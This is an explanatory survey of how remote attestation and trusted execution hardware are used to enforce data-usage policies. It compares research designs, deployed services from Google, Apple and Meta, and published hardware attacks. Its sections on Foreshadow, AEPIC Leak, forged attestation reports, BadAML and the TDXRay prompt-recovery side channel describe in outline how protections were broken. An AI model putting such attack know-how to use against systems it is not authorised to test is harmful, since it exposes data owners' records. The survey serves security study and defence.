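The research systems before Wagner's mostly put all enforcement on one machine. Companies that exchange data usually have several machines, so his framework, DataSov, divides the reference monitor's work among separate programs. An enforcement point intercepts each use of the data, and a decision point evaluates the policy. Information points supply facts the policy refers to, and execution points carry out duties such as writing a log entry.

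Wagner uses transitive attestation to check these programs. The owner attests only the first component, which is usually the receiving application with its enforcement point. That component attests the decision point before using it, and the decision point attests whichever information and execution points the policy requires. Each attestation also sets up an encrypted channel. If any check fails, the enforcement point denies access. An owner who deals only with the receiving application couldn't attest every program individually without first learning which other programs the policy will require and where they run. Separate checks also wouldn't show that the connections between the programs are secure.

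Every component in the chain needs reference values for the next one. Wagner keeps these values in a separate measurement store rather than compiling them into the programs. If they were compiled in, updating one component would change its hash and force developers to rebuild all the others. Two programs that attest each other could never be built, since each would have to contain the other's hash. The owner's side tells the first component which store the owner trusts, and each component passes this on, so the whole chain uses reference values that the owner accepts.

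Wagner tried the framework on a simulated factory. An assembly table records sensor data, work steps and video, which the manufacturer shares with a customer. The policy requires the table to remove the workers' names first. The customer may analyze the sensor data freely, but may analyze the work steps only after the manufacturer's server has logged a notice. The customer may use the video only if the workers have consented and the manufacturer's server has recorded the use.

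These policies show how a system can enforce some duties even when the host can switch it off. DataSov makes the duty a condition of access. If the customer blocks the message to the manufacturer's server, the duty fails and the decision point refuses the request. This works for a notice that must be sent before the data is used, but not for one due on the first of each month. The consent rule is weaker because the customer runs the information point that reports whether a worker has consented. Attestation can show that this program is unaltered, but not that somebody entered the right answers.

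The measured delays were small. Setting up a component, which includes one attestation and happens only once, took this long on average over 100 runs:

| Hardware | Time to set up a component |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 49 ms |
| Arm TrustZone with a TPM in software | 121 ms |
| Separate TPM chip | 219 ms |

On a small embedded board, the slowest machine in the test, the decision point evaluated a policy of ten rules with ten conditions each in about six milliseconds. A policy of 25 rules with 25 conditions each took 35 milliseconds. These times exclude any requests to other components. Checking a policy therefore appears to take little time, and the overhead in Lohmöller and colleagues' test probably came from processing the data inside enclaves.

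### A score for the owner

A chain of successful attestations can still include a component on weak hardware. Wagner therefore gives the owner a score between 0 and 1 for how far the system can enforce a particular policy in its current state. The weakest component the policy relies on limits the score, and adding components can never raise it. The dashboard converts the score into a grade, from A for over 90% to E for under 40%, and marks the passages of the policy least likely to hold. In one example, an information point on a TrustZone device lowered the score, so the owner could raise it by removing the rule that needed that device.

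The score combines the owner's trust in each operator with experts' estimates of each technology. An estimate consists of a trust value t and the expert's certainty c, both between 0 and 1. The system converts them into one number:

E = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here f is the value to assume when nothing is known, for example 0.5 for a neutral owner. For SGX's ability to protect data during processing against somebody who controls the machine, Wagner sets t at 0.987 and c at 0.85. A neutral owner gets 0.85 × 0.987 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.91. The same calculation with his other estimates gives:

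| Protection against somebody who controls the machine | TPM | Intel SGX | Arm TrustZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data during processing | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Data in storage | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Data against deletion | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The last row is low throughout because no processor can stop its owner from erasing a disk. If a policy requires a log of every use, Wagner recommends that someone trustworthy, ideally the data owner, keep the log.

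Wagner describes his estimates as illustrations drawn from published research, and says that reliable ones would require a panel of independent experts. He also assumes that nobody can tamper with the processor, but physical attacks published since then make the SGX figures look too high. The score is therefore more useful for finding the weakest part of a system than for estimating the probability that the policy will hold.

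### Data from several owners

*Styx* (Zhao, Wang et al., April 2026) argues that TEEs suit a different problem from data sharing. Hardware makers designed them mainly for outsourcing, in which one organization owns the data, chooses the program and rents somebody else's computer. That organization knows what its program does, so a matching hash is enough. When several hospitals pool patient data and an outside company supplies the program, each hospital receives a hash of software it didn't write. The hash is meaningful to the hospital only if it can examine the program, and the company may refuse to show its code. Attestation also doesn't cover what happens to the results. If the hospitals train a model to classify cancers, the model may reveal information about their patients, and a policy on the original records doesn't automatically apply to it.

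Zhao and colleagues respond by treating the program as untrusted, even though it runs inside the TEE. Their system, Styx, places it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can calculate freely but cannot directly access files or the network. Trusted software around the sandbox, called middleware, handles everything that goes in or out. The hospitals attest this middleware, which contains no trade secrets and can be open to inspection.

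Each hospital encrypts its data together with a policy that has three parts. Input rules can set conditions on the pooled data. For example, one hospital might require that its records make up no more than 20% of the training data. Program rules limit which programs may run, and output rules set who controls the result and which policy it must carry. Once the middleware has passed attestation and received the keys, it checks every hospital's input and program rules and decrypts the data only if all are satisfied. When the program produces a model, the middleware checks the output rules, then encrypts the model together with its own policy. A hospital can later query the model within a quota, or adapt it with more sensitive records for its own use, without obtaining a copy that it could pass on.

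The prototype runs on SGX. The first request for a key, which includes attestation, took about 135 milliseconds. Later requests to the same hospital took about 0.1 milliseconds, and each policy check took about 2 milliseconds. Programs in the sandbox ran 2.2 times slower on average in a general benchmark. When Zhao and colleagues moved the heavy calculations of a machine-learning library into the trusted middleware, the slowdown was only 1.03 times, but the hospitals then have to trust the library as well. These results aren't directly comparable with the 50-fold slowdown on the genomic platform, because that figure covered a complete exchange between companies.

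The sandbox reduces how much the hospitals must trust the program, but some trust remains. In the cancer example, the policy still lists approved training programs by hash. A malicious program could hide patient records in the model's parameters, and the output check would catch this only if somebody had written a rule to detect it. Zhao and colleagues also treat signals that a program sends by varying the processor's load as out of scope, and Styx cannot yet enforce policies inside graphics processors, which most large AI models need. The design would work in a confidential virtual machine, but the trusted computing base would then include a small operating system. A future version is more likely to take this form because Intel is ending SGX.

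*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating policy evaluation from data release when many organizations share data. Its contributors come from organizations including MLCommons, Google, Intel and Nvidia. In its main example, a hospital requires signatures from named officials, a fee, and proof that the receiving computer is a TEE. A researcher sends the signatures, the payment receipt and an attestation token to a policy engine. If these satisfy the policy, the engine issues a capability, a signed permission that names the TEE. The researcher presents it to a guardian, the program that holds the dataset. The guardian checks only that the capability was issued under the right policy, then sends the data over a secure channel to the named TEE.

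The hospital can now raise the fee or add a signature without changing the guardian. But the guardian can no longer detect a mistake, so anyone who corrupts the policy engine can obtain the data. Kassem and colleagues suggest running the engine in TEEs and recording its decisions on a ledger that several parties maintain. A capability issued under the old policy would also remain usable after the policy changed, unless it expired. A TEE can run any program, so Kassem and colleagues say that a real policy should also require, for example, that nobody can log in remotely and that the TEE runs a particular piece of code. The blueprint is a proposal and includes no measurements of a working system.

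### Services that use attestation today

In the services that Google, Apple and Meta have deployed, the data owner is a person with a phone and the recipient is the company's data center. The company writes the policy, and the user can only accept it or leave the feature off.

Google presented confidential federated analytics in March 2025, after using it to find new words that people type on its Gboard keyboard. Each phone encrypts the words and uploads them with an access policy that lists the permitted processing steps. A program running in a TEE holds the decryption keys and releases them only to programs that the policy allows and that pass attestation. Those programs combine the words from many phones and add random noise, so Google learns which words are common without learning who typed them. Of the three services, this one is closest to the research designs, because a separate policy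 accompanies the data.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Under its policy, servers may use a request's data only to answer it and must keep nothing afterwards. Apple attests the entire server, as a TPM design would. This is manageable because Apple builds the machine and reduces its operating system to what the service needs. Administrators have no remote shell for looking at requests. The phone encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers and sends it only if their software appears in a public log.

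Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The service uses confidential virtual machines and graphics processors with similar protection, and Meta promises not to retain messages after processing them. The phone compares the attested software with a list that an outside party keeps. However, researchers have reported a flaw in how the service tied its connections to attested machines. Meta and Apple both send requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. This makes it harder for an insider to direct a particular person's messages to a machine the insider has tampered with.

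| Service | Who sets the policy | Who could break it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's confidential federated analytics | Google, through the access policy attached to the data | The chip maker, somebody with physical access to the servers, or an attacker who finds a flaw in the key-holding program | The published code of the server programs that handle the data |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple, through the server software | Apple, which makes the chips, certifies the servers and writes the software, or an attacker who finds a flaw in them | The published server software, which researchers can also run on a Mac |
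| Meta's Private Processing | Meta, through the server software | The chip makers, somebody with physical access to the servers, or an attacker who finds a flaw in the software | The outside list of approved software, and the software that Meta releases to researchers |

In all three cases, the company also supplies the phone software that decides whether to send the data. A company that wanted to evade its own policy could change that software instead of attacking the server, and inspecting the server programs would not reveal the change.

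## How does a hash of the software show that the policy will be obeyed?

A hash alone doesn't show that the policy will be obeyed. It identifies the program a computer has loaded, but someone has to examine that program to find out what it does. When the physician's server receives the expected hash of the medical viewer, the physician can rule out a hidden "save" command only if someone has checked the viewer for one. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, trace the shortcomings of attestation to this difference between identifying a program and knowing how it behaves. In practice, the data owner usually relies on the vendor's description of the program's behavior.

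Each update changes the software's hash, even if the program behaves as before. If users can install a viewer's ten optional patches in any combination, the viewer has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions, each with its own hash. Haldar and colleagues expect an owner's list of approved software to lag behind such changes. Recipients might then put off security patches so that their computers keep passing attestation.

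### Published source code

If a company publishes its source code, anyone can look for back doors. But the processor measures the compiled program, so someone also has to show that it was compiled from the published source. Reproducible builds, the byte-identical builds that reference values require, make this possible. A reviewer compiles the source, computes the measurement and compares it with the one in the attestation report. A few skilled reviewers can do this and publish the reference value for everyone else.

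In practice, such builds are rare. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 TEE deployments from cloud marketplaces and a public list of SGX projects. Only 27 had published both their source code and something to compare a build with, either a reference measurement or the finished program. Wilde and colleagues compiled 25 of these and matched the measurement of ten, or 9% of all the deployments, though three of the ten required the developers' help. Many of the projects were academic prototypes, but leaving these out raises the success rate only to 12%.

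Most of the causes they could identify were mundane. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for running applications across several organizations, gave a different measurement until its developers revealed the directory they had built it in. Gramine's documentation named Ubuntu 22.04, but the official release was built on a Debian 11 machine. The problem was more fundamental for Secret Network, a blockchain advertised as offering confidential contracts, because its developers signed the SGX enclave with a secret key, so nobody else could reproduce it. Its newer SEV-SNP version is reproducible.

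These problems seem largely avoidable. Among commercial projects, three of the seven that used build tools designed for reproducibility passed, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. But when Wilde and colleagues interviewed twelve SGX developers, only one called reproducibility a priority.

Another option is an attestable build, in which a TEE compiles the program and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the compiled program. Reviewers then don't have to repeat the build, but they do have to trust the TEE hardware, as *Kettle* (2026) points out. They also need a reference value for the program that does the build, which should therefore be reproducible itself.

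A company could publish clean code for reviewers to read, then run a different version with a back door for one hospital. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that anyone can check a measurement against, and its operator can add entries but can't secretly remove them. If the hospital accepts only measurements in the log, the company must publicly log the altered version before using it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a proposed Code Transparency Service that would record signed claims about source code, builds and reviews in this way. A log doesn't prevent back doors, but it gives reviewers a chance to find them and leaves evidence of who released the program.

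### Certificates for properties

Many companies don't want to publish their code. In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed that a third party examine a computer's configuration and certify its properties, such as strict separation between programs. In one version of their design, attestation works like this:

1. The certifier signs a certificate stating that configuration S has property P.
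2. The owner sends a nonce, the required property and the public key of a certifier it trusts.
3. An extended TPM checks the certificate and compares S with the configuration in its own registers.
4. If everything matches, the TPM signs a statement containing P and the nonce.

The owner learns that the computer has the required property without learning which software it runs. Existing TPMs could not perform the third step, so Sadeghi and Stüble also suggested a zero-knowledge proof. It would show the owner that the computer's configuration has a valid certificate without revealing the configuration or the certificate.

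Updates also become easier, because the owner's policy names only the property and doesn't have to change. Once the certifier issues a certificate that the new version still has the property, the computer can move its sealed keys to that version.

The guarantee now depends on the certifier, which may make mistakes or favor whoever pays it. The certifier also has to revoke certificates when someone discovers a relevant bug, and an owner who can't see the configuration won't notice if the certifier fails to. Certificates could expire quickly, but Sadeghi and Stüble consider this unsatisfying.

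It is also hard to decide how precisely a certificate should describe a property. Nagarajan, Varadharajan and colleagues (2008), in *On the Applicability of Trusted Computing in Distributed Authorization Using Web Services*, use three levels of detail. A certificate can promise "privacy", privacy by deleting the data, or deletion on the seventh day after a transaction. The first promises very little and reveals very little about how the program works. A hospital could use the last in a policy, but it reveals more.

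Imamura replaces the certifier's judgment with an automated audit inside a TEE. The auditing program is open to inspection, while the code it examines stays secret. The owner receives three signed statements:

- The source code with hash h gave result V in a specified audit.
- The source code with hash h compiles to a program with measurement m.
- The recipient's computer is running a program with measurement m.

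Together, the statements show that the running program came from source code that gave result V. The prototype covers the first statement, using a standard scanner for security problems in Python code.

The result is only as informative as the audit. A fuzzer, which feeds a program many varied inputs, can show that no failure occurred during the test, but other inputs might still cause one. A developer could also run many audits and present only the favorable results. Imamura therefore recommends that owners specify in advance which audits they require.

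### Checking behavior on the recipient's computer

Haldar and colleagues have the recipient's computer check the application. Their design runs applications inside a trusted virtual machine, in this case a modified version of the software that runs Java programs. The owner sends the virtual machine a small program that checks the application. The virtual machine runs this program and reports the result, and any application that passes is acceptable, whatever its hash.

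They tested this on a file-sharing network modeled on Gnutella. In such networks, a malicious computer can flood a victim with requests by claiming that the victim's machine holds a popular file. The checking program confirmed that each computer had the files it offered and gave its own network address. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took about ten seconds with or without the checks.

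The owner still has to identify the virtual machine and its standard libraries by their hashes, and someone still has to examine that software, because a hash doesn't show what it does. The method is a real gain, though, because many applications can share the same virtual machine and libraries. It needs programs in a portable format such as Java's, because ordinary machine code has lost much of the structure that the checks rely on. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its chain of certificates began with the operating system.

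*Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) describes Nexus, an operating system that can combine several kinds of evidence. A policy can accept a program because a trusted party vouches for its hash, because an analysis has ruled out certain behavior, or because the system confines the program while it runs. Nexus expresses this evidence as statements of the form "P says S", where P is a program or other party and S is a claim. To open a file, a program must supply a proof that the available statements satisfy the file's policy. The reference monitor only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

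For example, the owner of a confidential file may want to let programs read it until 19 March, provided they cannot send it to the disk or the network. In Nexus, the disk and network drivers are separate processes that other programs can reach only through channels the system controls. An analysis program maps these channels and, if no chain of them leads from the reading program to either driver, issues a statement saying so. A movie company could use the same test to accept any player that cannot save or forward the film.

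To check the date, the reference monitor queries a trusted time service each time it checks the policy, because a signed statement that it is before 19 March would still have a valid signature on 20 March.

Sirer and colleagues also used Nexus to build a small social network, Fauxbook, whose developers cannot read its users' posts. The developers' code can store, cut and join posts but cannot examine their contents. It can therefore display a page of messages from friends, but it cannot count votes, because that depends on what people wrote. Checking credentials took about a millisecond. However, users have to trust the Nexus kernel and the analysis programs, and the analysis of channels would miss an indirect leak, such as a signal in the timing of a program's activity.

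### CAT, a public checker for secret programs

*Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) applies automatic checking to secret programs in SGX. Suppose a pharmaceutical company wants to search a hospital's records for drug trial candidates. The hospital won't hand over the records, and the company won't reveal its search program because it contains valuable genetic markers. The paper's design, CAT, puts a small public checker inside the enclave. Both sides attest the checker, and the hospital never sees the company's program.

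An older method, proof-carrying code, would require the company to supply a mathematical proof that its program is safe. Such proofs can be a thousand times as long as the program, and the software that creates or checks them can be large. CAT instead makes the company's compiler add safety checks to the program, so that the checker in the enclave only has to confirm that they are there:

1. The company compiles its program with a modified compiler. Before each instruction that writes to memory, the compiler inserts a test of the destination address. If the enclave occupies addresses 4000 to 4999 and the program tries to write to 5200, the test stops it.
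2. The compiler also lists every place to which the program may jump when it computes the destination of a jump while running.
3. The company attests the enclave and sends it the encrypted program and the list.
4. The checker loads the program without starting it. It follows every possible path through the code and confirms that the required tests are present. It also confirms that no jump lands between a test and the instruction that the test protects, since the program could otherwise skip the test.
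5. If anything is missing, the checker rejects the program. Otherwise it fills in the enclave's real addresses and starts the program.

Nobody has to trust the company's compiler. If the company removes a test to smuggle data out, the fourth step fails. The new code in the enclave comes to fewer than 2,000 lines, though it also relies on existing libraries, and the whole checker is a 1.9 MB file. CAT enforces seven policies, which Liu and colleagues number from P0 to P6:

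| Policy | How CAT enforces it |
|---|---|
| P0: Control what enters and leaves | The enclave offers only approved calls to the outside, encrypts the output and can limit its length |
| P1: No writing outside the enclave | A test precedes each instruction that writes to memory |
| P2: No leaks through the stack, where a program keeps temporary data | A test follows each instruction that explicitly moves the stack |
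| P3: No tampering with the enclave's critical data | Tests block writes to those addresses |
| P4: No changes to the code while it runs | Tests block writes to the memory that holds the code |
| P5: No unexpected jumps | The program compares each computed jump with the list, and each return address with a protected copy |
| P6: No suspiciously frequent interruptions | The program counts interruptions and stops if there are too many |

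The last policy addresses a type of side channel in which an operating system can repeatedly interrupt an enclave to observe which parts of memory it uses. The pattern may reveal the data. CAT cannot detect spying that causes no interruptions, such as some attacks through a cache shared by processor cores.

CAT also doesn't check whether the program calculates the right answer, and it can't stop the host from shutting the program down. The prototype doesn't support multithreaded programs, because one thread could change a value after another had checked it. It also doesn't support several data owners in turn, though Liu and colleagues suggest erasing each owner's data before loading the next owner's.

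Liu and colleagues measured some slowdowns above the 23% maximum they report. Of ten standard benchmark programs, the one that slowed most took 25% longer with policies P1 to P5 and 40% longer when P6 was added. Among more realistic programs, a credit-scoring program slowed by less than 20% with large inputs, and a web server's responses took 14% longer on average. A hospital could probably accept such delays when searching for trial candidates.

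### After the program has loaded

An attacker who exploits a bug after launch can make an approved program break the policy without changing its measurement. Suppose a medical viewer sets aside 64 bytes for a patient's name and doesn't check the length. An attacker sends a record with a 200-byte name, and the extra bytes overwrite the address where the program was going to continue. The attacker now chooses where the program jumps, and by chaining together fragments of the viewer's own code, can make it send a patient's record over the network.

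Sadeghi and Stüble state that attestation relies on the assumption that nobody can overwrite the computer's state after it has been measured. They considered this hard to ensure with the operating systems of the time.

If the system measures files as it loads them, as Linux can, the list also includes any library or script that arrives after launch. This matters for audits too because, as Imamura points out, a shared library can change without altering the audited program. But the attack through the patient's name loads no new file, so it adds nothing to the list.

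CAT's tests offer better protection here because they keep running while the program does. If the overwritten return address differs from the protected copy, the program stops. However, an attacker might use a bug to change the number of remaining readings from 1 to 1,000. That number is ordinary data inside the enclave, and changing it doesn't redirect the program, so the tests may all miss it.

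A program's behavior also depends on its settings and input, even without an attack. An attestation report can cover settings that are fixed at launch. Imamura describes how Confidential Containers, a system for running packaged applications in confidential virtual machines, puts the hash of a policy file into a separate field of the report. The software inside the virtual machine accepts only a file with that hash. An owner can then check the program and the policy against separate reference values, so changing a limit from ten readings to twenty doesn't require a new program.

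### Which policy terms can code enforce?

Even a correct program can enforce a rule only if the forbidden act has to go through it. A reference monitor can enforce a limit of ten readings because the recipient needs it to decrypt the record each time. It cannot control what a person does with the information after reading it.

| Policy term | Can measured code enforce it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
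| Only approved programs may read the data | Yes | A measurement of each program |
| At most ten readings | Yes | A counter that cannot run backwards |
| No reading after 15 March | Yes | A clock that the recipient cannot set |
| Send results only to the hospital | Yes | Control of every channel out of the protected area |
| Delete the data after use | Yes, inside the protected area | Assurance that no readable copy has left it |
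| Use the data only for medical research | In part, by limiting which programs may run | Trust in how people use the results |
| Do not tell anyone what the record contains | No, once a person has seen it | Trust in the reader, or a contract |
| Do not use the results to learn about individual patients | Not in general | Limits on what the results reveal |

The last row is a problem even when nobody at the receiving company sees the records. In the search for trial candidates, Liu and colleagues suggest that the hospital could limit each answer to one byte, which is enough to hold the number of suitable patients. Suppose the company asks how many patients carry a genetic marker, and the answer is 14. It then asks how many carry it if the search excludes a man born on 3 May 1961 in a particular village. The answer is 13, so the company knows that he carries the marker.

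CAT would accept both programs, because neither writes outside the enclave and both answers fit into one byte. The hospital can't see that the company designed the second program to expose one patient, because the programs are secret. A limit of one bit wouldn't help, since the company could ask whether that patient carries the marker. CAT can restrict a program to sending one answer, but a company that may run 1,000 programs could copy out a 1,000-byte record one byte at a time.

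The hospital could add random noise to the answers, as Google does with its keyboard statistics. If each count may be off by several patients, the difference between 14 and 13 reveals little about one man. But if each answer gets new noise, the company can repeat both questions and average the answers, so the hospital must also limit the number of questions. Measured code can add the noise and count the questions, but the hospital has to decide how much accuracy to give up for its patients' privacy.

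## How often has software alone broken the protection?

Even a correct program can enforce a policy only while the processor keeps the recipient out of the program's memory. Researchers have broken that protection many times with software alone. *SoK*, a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues better known as SGX.Fail, lists 29 kinds of attack on Intel's SGX, nearly all of which need only software. Researchers also published at least one software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP every year from 2023 to 2026.

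Many of these attacks leak a little information about one program. A few have exposed attestation keys, which is worse for usage policies. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a false report that approved software is running, then collect data from every owner who accepts the report. Reading an enclave's memory exposes only the data that owners have sent to that machine.

### Why side channels persist

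A protected program shares the processor's caches, which are small memories for recently used data, with the recipient's other software. Reading from a cache takes less time than reading from main memory, so another program can infer which parts of memory the protected program has used by timing its own reads.

Suppose a medical viewer looks up each patient's diagnosis in a table. The processor loads memory in 64-byte blocks, and each entry is 16 bytes, so four diagnoses share a block. An administrator who finds out which block the viewer used can narrow the diagnosis to four without decrypting anything.

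The recipient can repeat such measurements after almost every instruction by using the interruptions that CAT tries to limit. Information also leaks through other parts of the processor that programs compete for, and Intel's power readings revealed encryption keys until Intel restricted access to the readings.

Developers can defend a program by writing constant-time code, in which neither the order of the instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secrets. This works for encryption routines but is hard for a whole medical viewer. Processor makers could divide the shared parts of the processor among programs or empty them whenever the processor switches between programs. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Intel has not done this in advance and instead issues updates as researchers find new leaks. These updates leave 15 of the 29 attacks for enclave developers to deal with.

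AMD has closed several specific leaks, but Asad and colleagues note that side channels as a class remain outside SEV-SNP's threat model. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a valid attestation report that nobody can observe its data through a side channel.

### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, August 2018) showed that careful programming by enclave developers was not enough to keep their secrets safe. The attack it described read the memory of enclaves whose programs had no flaws.

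Foreshadow used speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting on later instructions before it has finished checking whether earlier ones are allowed. If a check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces of them remain in the cache. An earlier attack of this type, Meltdown, failed against SGX because the processor returns a dummy value when outside software tries to read an enclave. Foreshadow avoided the dummy value, so the processor briefly worked with the enclave's real contents and left traces of them in the cache.

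*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that compromised far more than one program's data. It could read an enclave's entire memory even while the enclave was not running, and its basic version did not need administrator rights. It also exposed sealing keys. With such a key, a recipient could open a sealed file, change the number of remaining views from one to ten, and seal it again without the enclave detecting the change.

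Van Bulck and colleagues then attacked Intel's quoting enclave and extracted the attestation key. They used it to sign false reports, which Intel's attestation service accepted. EPID's group signatures made this worse because a verifier could not tell which reports came from the leaked key, so that one key was enough to cast doubt on every SGX report until Intel revoked it.

Foreshadow affected Intel's Core processors with SGX, and two related flaws weakened the isolation between ordinary virtual machines. Intel fixed the problem with new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor, but operating systems and hypervisors also needed updates. For full protection, owners also had to turn off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Nobody can say whether criminals used the attack before these fixes. According to the researchers' website, *Foreshadow*,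 it leaves no traces in typical log files.

### Known flaws on trusted machines

A fix protects a data owner only if the verifier rejects machines that lack it. The SGX.Fail study found that verifiers could take months to start doing so.

*ÆPIC Leak* describes a bug in several recent Intel processors. When software read certain undefined addresses, the processor returned leftover data from earlier operations, including data from enclaves. Attackers could use the bug to extract attestation keys within seconds. Researchers told Intel about it in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022, but two months later Intel's attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as trusted. Intel had planned to change this on 7 March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues intervened, it moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some processors, and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

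Intel held back because many honest users could not yet install the fix. A machine's security version is set early in start-up, before the operating system loads, so an update had to come through the motherboard's firmware. Van Schaik and colleagues examined about 173,000 microcode updates from six computer and motherboard makers. Half of a typical maker's products had a fix 52 days after a flaw became public. The fastest maker, HP, took 25 days and the slowest, Lenovo, took 125. These figures exclude products that never received a fix. Intel has since introduced a way for operating systems to install such updates on machines that use its newer attestation scheme, DCAP.

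Van Schaik and colleagues showed the harm the delay could do on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential contracts in SGX enclaves. Every enclave on the network held the same master secret, from which it derived the keys for all transactions. The researchers bought a vulnerable server and registered it as an ordinary member. Because the server passed attestation, its enclave received the secret, which they then extracted with ÆPIC Leak. The secret would have let them read every confidential transaction since the contracts started in September 2020, but not steal funds directly. They decrypted only their own transactions.

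Secret Network's developers stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022, three days after hearing from the researchers, and later moved the network to a new master secret. But anyone who had registered a vulnerable machine in the eight weeks before the freeze could still extract the old secret. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the study's website, registering took no special skill, and an attacker could leave the harder step of extracting the secret for later. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were vulnerable.

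CyberLink's video player, PowerDVD, was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and it used SGX to keep the disc keys from the PCs' owners. CyberLink deliberately accepted out-of-date machines because requiring full updates would have shut out many paying customers. The researchers extracted an unpatched computer's attestation key with Foreshadow, an attack that was by then four years old, and used the key to send CyberLink's server a forged report. The server delivered the disc keys to a program running outside SGX, and the researchers used them to play a disc in another video player on a computer without SGX.

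Like CyberLink, a hospital would have to choose whether to accept machines with known flaws. Rejecting them all may lock out consultants who are waiting for an update, but accepting them lets a dishonest consultant keep a machine unpatched on purpose.

### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines can be attacked in more ways, because the hypervisor still delivers their interrupts, manages their memory and controls how they start. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews how researchers have used each of these functions against SEV-SNP.

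Some attacks rely on faults in the processor itself. CacheWarp (2023) used a faulty instruction to undo a guest's recent changes to its memory, so the guest continued with old data. An attacker might use this to get around a limit on views by undoing each reduction in the number remaining. StackWarp (2026) used a fault in how processor cores keep track of a program's temporary data, and it could divert a guest's program or corrupt its data. The fault affected every AMD processor generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD issued microcode updates for both attacks.

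Heckler and WeSee (2024) sent unexpected interrupts to the guest. The guest's kernel responded as if they were genuine, which let the attacker change how the guest's programs ran. Heckler also worked against Intel TDX. Changes to Linux addressed the problem, and SEV-SNP has a mode that prevents the hypervisor from injecting arbitrary interrupts.

The period before a guest starts is another weak point. The hardware keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and RMPocalypse (2025) interfered with that table while the processor was still setting it up. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists three generations of EPYC server processors as affected, Zen 3 to Zen 5. Fabricked (2026) bypassed SEV-SNP's protections by redirecting traffic inside the processor during start-up. AMD has fixed both in firmware.

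EntrySign (2025) let an administrator load malicious microcode onto AMD processors. The processors accept microcode only with a valid signature, but the signature check was weak enough that an attacker could make altered code pass. The attacker could then read and change a guest's data. AMD released new microcode and made the fix visible in the attestation report, so a data owner can reject machines that lack it.

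BadAML (2025) is a particular problem for attestation because it leaves the measurement unchanged. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs for the guest's kernel to run. The launch measurement does not cover the tables, so a malicious host could insert its own code into a guest and the attestation report would still match the reference value. Shen and Qin recommend using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to isolate sensitive parts of the guest from such code.

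Side channels also affect trusted execution in virtual machines. AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. By watching for repeated values, a hypervisor could learn when the data changed and sometimes recover it. AMD's newer processors can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, and a data owner can require this setting.

TDXdown (2024) defeated Intel TDX's defense against a host running a guest one instruction at a time. Intel fixed that weakness in TDX's own software. TDXRay (2026), by researchers at UC San Diego, Google and the German research center CISPA, recovered users' prompts to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of it in a table. The host watched which parts of the table the tokenizer used and reconstructed the prompts word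 for word. Developers could prevent this by writing a tokenizer that uses memory the same way for every text, but existing ones are built for speed.

### Timing flaws in TPMs

A TPM's response times can reveal its secrets, even if it is a separate chip that shares no cache with the recipient's programs. In 2019, the attack TPM-FAIL recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM, which runs inside the computer's chipset, and from a separate chip made by STMicroelectronics. On both, signing time varied slightly with a secret random number, so an attacker who timed many signatures could calculate the key. For Intel's TPM, this took between 4 and 20 minutes on the machine itself. Recovering a server's key over a fast network took about five hours.

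An attacker who steals the key that signs attestation reports can fake any sequence of boot measurements. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip. TPMs also have ordinary programming errors. Neowin's *AMD Ryzen 9000, 8000, 7000 CPUs have a vulnerable TPM-Pluton* reports a 2025 flaw that let an attacker read data from the TPM by sending it malicious commands. AMD has since corrected the firmware.

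### The root seed of AMD's EPYC Milan

AMD designed SEV-SNP to survive flaws in its firmware. Its predecessors, SEV and SEV-ES, used one fixed signing key for each chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports listing any firmware version. SEV-SNP prevents this by using a different key for each firmware version, as long as old firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer firmware.

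The keys come from a root seed, a secret number that AMD stores in the chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set once and never reset. Versions run from 0 to 255. At start-up, the chip's built-in code hashes the root seed again and again and passes on only the value for the installed version:

s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

The chip hashes the seed more times for lower versions. In a toy example with six versions, the root seed is 23, and the hash function H squares a number and takes the remainder after division by 97.

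| Firmware version | Calculation | Seed for this version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Root seed | 23 |
| 4 | 23² = 529 | 44 |
| 3 | 44² = 1936 | 93 |
| 2 | 93² = 8649 | 16 |
| 1 | 16² = 256 | 62 |
| 0 | 62² = 3844 | 61 |

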